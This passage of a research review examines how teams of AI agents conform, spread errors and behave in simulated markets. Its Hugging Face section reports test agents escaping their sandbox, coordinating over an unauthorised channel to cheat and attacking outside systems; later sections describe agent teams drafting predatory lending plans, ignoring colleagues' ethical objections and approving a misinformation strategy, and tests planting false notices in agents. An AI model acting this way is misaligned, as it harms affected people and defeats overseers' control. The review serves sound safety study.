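The averages in the third column show that each remedy delayed the loss by only about one round, but they leave out groups whose variance never halved. Order-balanced debate looks much better in the last column, because it almost eliminated one-sided endings. However, the rating model that measured this result also decided when an agent could change its position. Nobody measured the quality of the arguments, so the method may also have made agents less willing to respond to good ones.

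Ganesh and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They ran each team ten times with different random choices. The code's wording and the exact scores varied, but the same problems came back.

A more practical solution may be to collect the agents' answers before they talk. Fadel and colleagues recommend this because 62 to 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had occurred by the second round. The bank could record each document reader's figure first and count only those figures as votes. The readers could then discuss any differences, and a member of staff could read their arguments without treating a later change of mind as another independent opinion. This wouldn't remove errors that the readers shared from the start, but it would stop the discussion from adding to them.

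### Groups built from different models

Copies of one model may agree too easily, but using different models did not help in the 16 mixed teams that Ganesh and colleagues tested. These teams still amplified particular security flaws, spread the planted bias and widened the gaps between research areas.

These teams mostly used different models for different jobs, rather than for agents doing the same job. In the coding teams, one model wrote the program and another played all four reviewers. In the peer review teams, the paper's author, the reviewers and the agent that summarised the discussion used different models, but the three reviewers shared one. Only the hiring teams put different models on the same panel, so they are good evidence that a biased colleague can sway several different models. We can't tell from the coding results whether four reviewers running on four models would have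 caught more flaws.

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems more favourable to mixing different models. The researchers had 48 agents judge medical statements, such as that the drug terbutaline treats asthma. Each agent could call a statement correct, incorrect or neither, and then saw how many of its neighbours agreed, along with their job titles. Some groups were copies of one general model with different job titles. Others also included models trained further in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics.

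Job titles made little difference to the groups. In groups of copies of one model, the share of agents giving the most common answer rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points over ten rounds, partly because all the copies agreed from the start in 65% of runs. In groups with specialist models, that share started at 70% and rose by 17 to 19 points. Giving the specialists job titles that matched their training had no detectable effect on this rise.

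A larger change here means the specialists lost more of their differences, which is hardly an advantage in itself. But they started with more differences, and even after ten rounds they agreed less than the copies did. Mixing models therefore preserved some variety but did not prevent convergence.

This is compatible with Ganesh and colleagues' findings, because they measured how scores change rather than how much variety remains. Suppose a mixed panel starts with a variance of 2 and a panel of copies starts with 0.5. If discussion halves both, the panels show the same degree of conformity, but the mixed panel still has four times the variance.

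The studies also varied their models in different ways. Savcisens and colleagues used a single family of models but gave the group members different further training. Ganesh and colleagues combined models from different companies, which may have learned much the same things about writing secure code. This could explain why their mixed teams kept the same blind spots, but it doesn't show that specialist training would solve the problem. A chemistry model may disagree about a drug because it has useful knowledge or because its extra training made it worse at medicine, and both would count as variety under the measure of consensus.

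A third experiment suggests that how agents are organised can also matter a great deal. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss ideas and write research proposals, 1,000 for each arrangement. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas, counting ten near-copies as roughly one. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers who worked as equals scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

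Senior characters produced more varied ideas than junior ones when they worked as equals, so Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than to seniority alone. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The different arrangements ranked in the same order when groups mixed several models, so a varied group of models can still lose variety because of how it is organised.

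Assigned characters mattered much more in this experiment than job titles did in the medical one. The tasks may explain this. A medical statement allowed only three answers, and copies of one model usually chose the same one whatever their title. Instructions about an agent's character and whom it should follow have far more room to affect a research proposal. Chen and colleagues also compared proposals from separate discussions, whereas the other experiments compared agents within one discussion. Within one discussion, their agents' ideas became somewhat more varied over time, even as the group settled on a general direction.

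For a bank that wants a second opinion, the most useful difference between models is in which payslips they misread. Tieman and Markou got a modest gain from choosing varied models, but those models voted without any discussion. None of these experiments tested whether such a gain remains once the models talk to each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the channel at its height, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised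 that this was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help their peers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their original goal. The 90% figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the ones that found the channel were often already looking for ways to cheat. Without a comparison group of different models or of agents that couldn't communicate, it's also impossible to tell from the incident how much was due to the shared model and how much to the messages. But the incident does show that having many agents is no safeguard in itself, since hundreds joined in when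 they could have acted as a check on the rest.

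## One agent against a team of agents on the same task

Two recent studies gave the same tasks to a single agent and to teams, a comparison that was missing from the Hugging Face incident. The teams were small and cooperative, and nearly all consisted of copies of one model. Both studies scored the finished work, so they can help us judge whether dividing a job among agents makes it more likely to go wrong, but not how likely a whole economy of such agents is to stop working.

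### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied shared wrong answers.) The teams worked as follows:

- In an independent team, three agents work without any contact, and software joins their outputs together.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
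- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks their work and assembles the result.
- A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested each design with eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for a total of 260 combinations. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

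| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
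| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's in financial analysis to 70.0% worse in planning. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse, so using more agents neither helped nor hurt in general.

How a team compares with a single agent depends mostly on whether the work can be split into independent parts. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. Making a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, then putting six blocks in place, then crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could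 already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work, while the other two added messages to read and more chances to misunderstand.

The bank's loan applications have elements of both. Agents could check an applicant's identity and read the payslips at the same time, but none can score the risk until one has estimated the income.

Kim and colleagues tried to give every design the same amount of computing, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more. A centralised team succeeded about as often as a single agent overall but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The listed settings also allow a single agent ten steps, compared with up to 45 for the three workers in a centralised team. Some of the gain in financial analysis may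 therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it up. The teams' losses in planning are harder to explain by unequal computing, because extra computing should have helped them there too.

Independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but the software only joined the three outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote, so this isn't evidence against redundancy. A bank would similarly get little from three document readers if it put all three income figures in the file without comparing them.

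The study also provides little evidence about using different models. In 12 of its 13 extra web-search tests of mixed teams, the researchers combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up of the stronger model, and mixed debating teams did 2 points better. The only team that combined two companies' models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5, got 17% of tasks right. One poor result can't show whether models from different companies catch more of each other's mistakes, and the test didn't measure this.

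### Whether teams stop helping as agents improve

Kim and colleagues report that using a team brings little or no benefit once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to fix, while coordination takes as much work as before. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

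The averages in the table fit the rule less neatly. Single agents completed 62.9% of office tasks, well above the limit, yet debating teams still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, single agents were below the limit, but centralised teams did a fifth worse.

The 260 results also provide less evidence than 260 independent ones would, because they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When the researchers allowed for this, the pattern behind the rule, that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better, was no longer statistically significant. Its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A related result remained significant, but it shows only that performance is higher on tasks that a single agent does well. The 45% figure is best treated as a rough description of these benchmarks.

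Tests with three newer models are consistent with the rule. On web-search tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, so the model that did best alone gained least from working in a team. The researchers had also fitted a formula that correctly predicted the best design for 87% of combinations not used to fit it. For all three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best.

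If the pattern holds, getting more done will become a weaker reason to use teams as models improve. A company may still want many agents because they are cheaper or faster, though the study didn't test either advantage on very long tasks.

### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that an independent team gives a wrong answer 17 times as often as a single agent.

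The paper uses two different measures. The task-level measure compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

Task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

The 17.2 comes from the trace-level measure, which the researchers estimated from execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what the agents wrote and did. It is meant to capture the extra work that results when agents fail to coordinate. A team can do a lot of unnecessary work and still reach the right answer, so a high score on this measure need not mean many more failed tasks.

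| Design | Average success | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The task-level figures in the table follow from the average success rates. The paper gives a slightly higher range of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the effect is small either way. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents, and decentralised teams slightly less often.

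It is also unclear what the 17.2 represents. Agents in an independent team never exchange messages, and the researchers found no coordination failures in these teams when they sorted errors by type. Yet these teams have by far the highest score on a measure of the work that coordination failures cause. The score by itself also did not help predict how often a team would succeed. The task-level figure is a better measure of how much riskier a team is.

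One common error was leaving out something an agent had established earlier. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones, so an orchestrator that reads everybody's work seems to catch many omissions. Adding direct messages between the workers led to more misread messages, conflicts over who does what and similar failures. These occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

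None of these figures measures whether the agents' errors were independent. The agents in most teams were copies of one model, and the researchers measured how similar the agents' outputs were but not how often the agents were wrong about the same thing.

### How one error spreads through a team

Success rates also don't show how a mistake spreads from one agent to the next. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model borrowed from the study of epidemics to trace how a single false claim, such as a wrong income figure, spreads through a group of agents that read one another's messages.

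Let sᵢ be the chance that agent i currently accepts the claim. In each round, an agent that accepts it passes it on to a given reader with probability β, and an agent that accepts it drops it again with probability δ. An agent that reads k others picks up the claim if at least one of them passes it on:

Chance of picking it up = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…(1 − βsₖ)

New sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × chance of picking it up

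For example, suppose the bank's risk scorer reads messages from two agents, each of which accepts the wrong income with probability 50%, and β is 0.4. Each agent passes the error on to the scorer with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the scorer accepts it with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

While few agents accept the claim, these chances nearly add up, which gives a simple condition for early growth:

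βρ(A) > δ

The error spreads if agents pass it on faster than they drop it. A is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed a message back into the group. ρ(A) is 4 when five agents all read each other, but only 2 when four agents exchange messages only with a coordinator.

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In the group where everyone reads everyone, βρ(A) is 0.4, so the error grows by about 10% a round. With the same agents and a coordinator in the middle, βρ(A) is 0.2, so the error shrinks by about 10% a round.

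Dense connections protected against small shocks in the bank models, but in this model they can only make things worse. That result follows partly from the assumption that an agent's chance of dropping the claim stays the same however many correct messages it reads. Real agents can sometimes correct each other's errors.

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They did this 20 times for each pattern of connections, then chose the values of β and δ that best fitted the counts. The fitted curves matched the counts closely, but this isn't a demanding test, because they adjusted two parameters to fit four data points per pattern. The codeword also had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to doubt it. When every agent read every other agent, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = only 0.025.

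The test also provides little evidence about the growth condition. Where the condition applied, the fitted values were far above the threshold, so nobody saw an error die out just below it. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is zero because no message comes back. The condition then predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents, because an error can travel down the chain once without feedback.

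The bank's five specialists are in this situation. A misread income can pass from the document reader to the final decision without anyone sending it back, so a bank that relied on the condition would conclude that its most fragile arrangement was safe. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a theoretical rule of thumb rather than a guarantee.

They also tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They planted it in one agent's instructions in teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did, even though several of the teams had a reviewer. How far the error spread depended heavily on which agent had it. In two frameworks with a coordinator, the infection rate was 100% when the coordinator had the notice, but only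 9.7% and 15.9% when an ordinary worker had it.

This is good evidence that a team can fail to correct an error and that an orchestrator is a weak point, but it isn't evidence that one agent would be safer, because there was no single agent to compare. A single agent with a false notice in its instructions would probably have believed it too.

### Teams that put the client first

A team can also do what its client asked and still cause harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), using 12 tasks in which unethical choices could improve business results. The study came out of research programmes involving Anthropic, and its main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

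Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which US federal agencies punished companies. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before writing its proposal. Seven language models from different providers scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

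One request came from a bank that wanted to make 25% more profit from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities who refinanced repeatedly or paid late fees. In the paper's printed example, the single agent refused to target these people and suggested helping customers build good credit instead. A team proposed finding such customers by postcode, selling them loans that would take longer to repay, and preparing paperwork to defend this to regulators. The single agent scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

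Across the ten consultancy tasks, teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics, so Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison without refusals. The gap was still 2.27 points. Single agents that did what the client asked averaged 5.75, which puts the teams at about 3.5.

The business scores should be read with more caution. The scoring instructions penalise a proposal that switches to a more ethical problem than the one the client described, so an agent that refuses is bound to score badly. A client might prefer the refusal if it avoids a fine of several hundred million dollars.

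The other two tasks were in software, where the researchers could measure results directly, without relying on anyone's opinion of what is ethical. One was to recommend 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the teams got more views but recommended more false stories, and they spent less on patients but missed more cases of sepsis.

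All 12 tasks were designed to put profit in conflict with ethics, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how often teams behave badly in ordinary work.

As a check on the language models' scores, people rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. Their instructions were to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The language models gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much they would have agreed with each other.

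### How the constraints were lost

The extra agents didn't catch problems that a single agent misses. Shen and colleagues read what the agents had written and found two reasons why.

The first was the division of labour. A manager split the task into parts, and anything it didn't write into a part tended to get lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, mostly did them without raising any. A single agent had to keep track of the whole request, and it always considered the ethics explicitly.

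In a news recommender built by a team of agents, one agent wrote documentation stating that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put articles with higher misinformation scores nearer the top. Of the 50 articles recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. This looks more like a programming mistake than a decision to mislead readers, and a more careful team might have caught it on technical grounds alone.

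The other reason was that agents ignored concerns or didn't raise them. In the consultancy, agents working on their own parts ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and left those colleagues out of later emails. In the software teams, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent devised a strategy that would maximise misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

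These explanations fit the results well, but they come from reading examples, so they are less certain than the scores. On the news task, single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 attempts, while the teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

The same model identified the ethical problem when it had the whole task, so the team's failure wasn't caused by a blind spot common to every copy. This makes it different from the shared errors in earlier sections. Replacing some of the copies with models from another company might not help, because an agent given only a spreadsheet of revenue projections can't detect a problem in a plan it hasn't seen.

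It also shows a drawback of Drexler's idea of giving each system only the information its task requires. Withholding information can keep an agent from joining a harmful scheme, but it may also keep the agent from recognising one. If the bank's income estimator never sees the loan terms, it is less able to plot against customers, and it can't notice that the terms are predatory either.

Kim and colleagues' finding that orchestrators reduced omissions need not contradict this, because they counted facts that an agent had established earlier and then failed to use. An orchestrator can check for those facts if it can identify them as relevant to the answer. In the consultancy, the managers were also working towards the client's goal, which did not require them to pass on an ethical objection.

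### Whether a different team or a better model helps

Reorganising the team made little difference. Shen and colleagues built 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents, varying who reported to whom, who could email whom, and how many were specialists. Hierarchies and teams built around a hub did slightly worse on both business and ethics, but no structure removed the problem. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

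The agents' instructions had more effect. In some versions of the consultancy, the researchers told some agents to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents in an otherwise well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching improvement in business results. The well-behaved majority did not contain them, contrary to what the balance-of-power argument would lead us to hope. But these agents shared a goal, and agents with opposing interests might be quicker to object.

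Results also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but teams and single agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about equally badly on ethics. With GPT-5-Mini, single agents often did better on business because agents in teams kept failing to send emails in the right format. Since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's principles, the researchers also scored the OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published guidelines, and found a difference between teams and single agents in only some scenarios.

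The most useful comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
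| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The teams' business advantage almost disappeared too, which suggests that much of it had come from doing things a single agent would not do. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false stories both alone and in teams, but the gap between single agents and teams stayed the same.

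The averages also hide some bad outcomes. In two of the consultancy scenarios, one about an election and one about a car factory, Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally wrote proposals with very low ethics scores. A bank that used such a team for thousands of decisions would care about these rare cases as well as the average.

Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a more cautious title, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, which suits these mixed results better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. A company therefore has to test the assembled team on the whole job. A bank that tested Opus 4.1 alone with the request for more profitable loans could well have seen it refuse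 and concluded that a team of such agents would refuse too.

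## Simulated financial markets run by language-model traders

A company can test a team of agents on a whole job before using it, but nobody can test a whole financial market this way because its agents belong to competing firms. Researchers simulate one instead. Two simulations from autumn 2026 seem at first to disagree. In one, traders with similar reasoning can drive a share's price far from its true value. In the other, a market-wide sell-off is just as bad when investors' AI advisers run on ten companies' models as when most run on one company's.

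The danger predates language models. Ross and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules of thumb reacted in the same way at the same time and briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of shares.

### What traders do besides correcting prices

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps to close it. The same trader may also buy because the price has been rising, or hold back because an analyst sounded gloomy. Ross and colleagues separate these influences by fitting a line to each language model's trades:

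Trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Here λ measures how strongly the model reacts to mispricing, and the remainder covers everything else. As in the averaging formula, the part of the remainder that traders share doesn't cancel out in a large market.

The researchers gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

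The correlation was higher among models that were better at general tasks, whether ability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Having the same maker did not significantly affect the correlation.

One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of such models can't reduce the variance below about 0.010, which is roughly what averaging two independent traders with the same variance would achieve.

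A shared remainder may reflect sound judgement rather than a shared mistake. When prices swing wildly, buying less may be sensible for every trader, and capable models may agree because they have all detected the swings. Weaker models could also look more independent than they are, because erratic answers lower the correlation between models even when their underlying habits are the same. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 21 pairs also provide less evidence than 21 independent measurements would, because each model appears in six of them.

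The result about makers is even weaker. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs with the same maker. That is too few to show that the maker doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison of wrong answers is better evidence. On the Helm leaderboard, they also found that accuracy mattered more than the maker.

### Better prices when the information is sound

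Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders run on a language model, and the others buy and sell at random. The price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand.

For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language-model traders replaced random ones. The table shows markets where every trader ran on a language model.

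| Model | Score on the general test | Reaction to mispricing (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model with the lowest test score priced the share best, because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but we can't infer from a model's general ability how well a market full of its copies will work.

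Thinking alike was an advantage in these markets, because traders who can all see that a share is worth 120 move the price there faster than traders who disagree about its value.

The test was fairly easy, though. The agents received an estimate of the true value, so they didn't have to work it out from accounts or news. They also only had to do better than traders who ignored value. A market of competent people would have been a harder comparison.

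### When every trader reads the same false story

In each round of the next experiment, every agent also read eight comments about the share. In one version, the comments were vague and conflicting. In the other, all eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

If a share's estimated value is 120 and its price is 100, an agent should buy. But an agent that believes the comments and cuts the estimate by a quarter will value the share at only 90 and sell, which pushes the price even further below 120.

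With the vague comments, every order the agents placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false ones, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The pricing error grew with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AIs, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, who were unaffected by the comments because they read nothing.

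These figures show how much damage a falsehood can do once traders believe it. They don't show that AI traders are more gullible than people, because no people took part, and a person who trusted eight unanimous analysts might well have sold too. The simulation also left out anyone who knew the truth and could profit by buying the underpriced share. The agents were partly following an instruction, since the comments included directions on how to trade, and a real rumour would usually be less direct.

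Within each market, all the AI traders ran on the same model, so the experiments did not test whether a mixed population would have done better. The same comments misled all three models, which suggests that mixing them would have helped only a little.

The paper's title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, goes further than its experiments. The 64 scenarios showed that capable models from different companies behave more alike, and the markets showed that traders running on one model can go wrong together. No experiment tested whether a market with different models in it becomes less stable when the models are more capable. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and was misled most often, which fits the title, but it is only one case.

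### Advisers that sell at the same moment

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates apps that use AI agents to manage people's savings. Each client's agent reads the news, decides which shares to prefer, checks the portfolio's risk, and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Their opinions are random numbers, correlated as measurements of real models suggest. The market consists of 20 large US companies, with their actual daily returns from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, AI advisers manage 5% of the market.

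Kohli first works out how many independent opinions such a market contains. One company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and at the measured market shares, two randomly chosen clients have a 66% chance of using the same company's model. If they do, the part of their agents' opinions that comes from the model is identical. If they don't, it has a correlation of 0.48, a figure that Kohli takes from Ross and colleagues. Kohli also assumes that 40% of the variance in agents' opinions comes from clients' personal circumstances, which are unrelated. This gives:

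Average correlation = 0.6 × (0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.48) = 0.49

Effective number = 1 / 0.49 = about 2.0

The investments of millions of clients therefore reflect about two independent opinions. Even if those clients were spread evenly across a huge number of companies, the effective number of independent opinions would rise only to 3.5.

Kohli found that one AI company's dominance did not detectably worsen sell-offs, although we might expect it to in a market with so few independent opinions. Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trades pushed the whole market down over five days, and took the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. With advisers managing 5% of the market, this fall was 1.41%. Spreading their clients evenly over ten AI companies changed it by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%.

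This happens because the agents mostly judge which shares are better than others. Suppose one company's model starts rating banks above oil companies. Its clients' agents sell oil shares and buy bank shares, which moves those prices but barely moves the market as a whole. The whole market falls only if many agents sell shares for cash at once.

In the simulation, the agents sell shares mainly because of two automatic safety rules. Under the first, half of the agents limit the volatility of their client's portfolio. A client who normally keeps 60% of their savings in shares has a limit of 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18%, the agent keeps two thirds of the shares (12/18) and sells the rest. Under the second, 30% of the agents halve a client's shareholding once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

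Both rules are reasonable for an individual client. But all the agents estimate volatility from the same prices in the same way, so many sell at the same time, whichever company's model they use. Their selling lowers prices further and increases volatility and losses, which can set off more selling. Kohli compares this to October 1987, when investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that required selling as prices fell.

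Speed makes the problem worse. Kohli compared the AI advisers, which check risk every day and trade at once, with older automated advisers that have the same opinions but review each client once a month on staggered dates. The AI advisers caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, but this estimate is quite uncertain because it comes from only three runs at each level of adoption.

Kohli's result about AI companies is partly built into the simulation, because the safety rules work the same way whatever model an agent uses. If real agents decide for themselves when a market looks dangerous, the choice of model could matter much more. Before applying the result to a real app, a regulator would need to know whether the app sells according to fixed rules or the language model's judgment.

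### What reduced the selling

Kohli tried several remedies in otherwise identical markets.

| Remedy | Change in the size of extreme market falls caused by advisers |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten AI companies | +0.2% |
| Tailor opinions more closely to each client | +3% to +6% |
| Add random noise to each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Spread each trade over ten days | −36% |
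| Vary the settings of the safety rules | −43% to −52% |
| Limit advisers' total daily trading when it gets heavy | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a trading limit together | −63% |

Varying the settings works because agents with different limits sell on different days. Every client still has a safety rule, but one client's agent might sell when volatility reaches 10% and another's at 14%. Spreading trades over several days gives buyers time to arrive before more shares go on sale.

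The trading limit is a circuit breaker that applies only to the AI advisers. The strictest version achieved the largest reduction of any single remedy, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days, too often to count as an emergency measure. A looser version restricted trading on 15% of days when used alone. When combined with varied settings and slower trades, it restricted trading on fewer than 1% of days, because the other two remedies had already prevented most of the sudden selling.

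The most effective remedy also depends on the safety rule. When every agent had a volatility limit, varying the settings across agents cut extreme falls by 65%, and slowing trading cut them by 19%. When every agent instead sold after a 15% loss, slowing trading cut extreme falls by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times, so there was less synchronised selling to prevent.

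Adding random noise was the worst option. It made the agents' opinions more independent but also made the agents trade constantly. At the highest setting, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year, instead of the usual once. This cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year, and the extreme falls got bigger.

Kohli still recommends varied models to stop clients from crowding into the same few shares, but the simulations support this only weakly. Spreading clients over ten companies reduced the price distortion from crowding by 1% to 5%, while tailoring opinions to each client reduced it by 10% to 15%.

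### Which results depend on the assumptions

The 63% reduction is the most robust of Kohli's numbers. Under 14 alternative assumptions, for example about how strongly trades move prices or how many agents use safety rules, the combined remedies reduced extreme falls by 59% to 70%, with no measurable cost for clients. But these alternatives all keep the same basic design, and none includes professional traders who see the selling coming. Such traders might buy the cheap shares, or sell first and make the fall worse.

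The size of the falls is much less certain. Raising the effect of trades on prices from half to one and a half times the original setting increases the extreme fall from under 1% to over 3%. The size also depends on how much money AI advisers manage. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with advisers holding 10% of the market, they deepened a 40% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, with an equally large margin of error.

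In a replay of the 2008 crash, the same advisers slightly raised the market's lowest point. That crash was slower, so the agents sold early and had started buying again before prices reached the bottom. The danger therefore comes mainly from sudden crashes.

One variation came close to a failure of the whole system. In it, Kohli assumed that volatility drives buyers away more strongly than in the 14 standard variations. The market collapsed in one of three runs, with prices drifting without limit. With the combined remedies, it stayed stable in all three. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely such a collapse is, but they show that a market can seem to absorb the selling well until buyers become a little more cautious.

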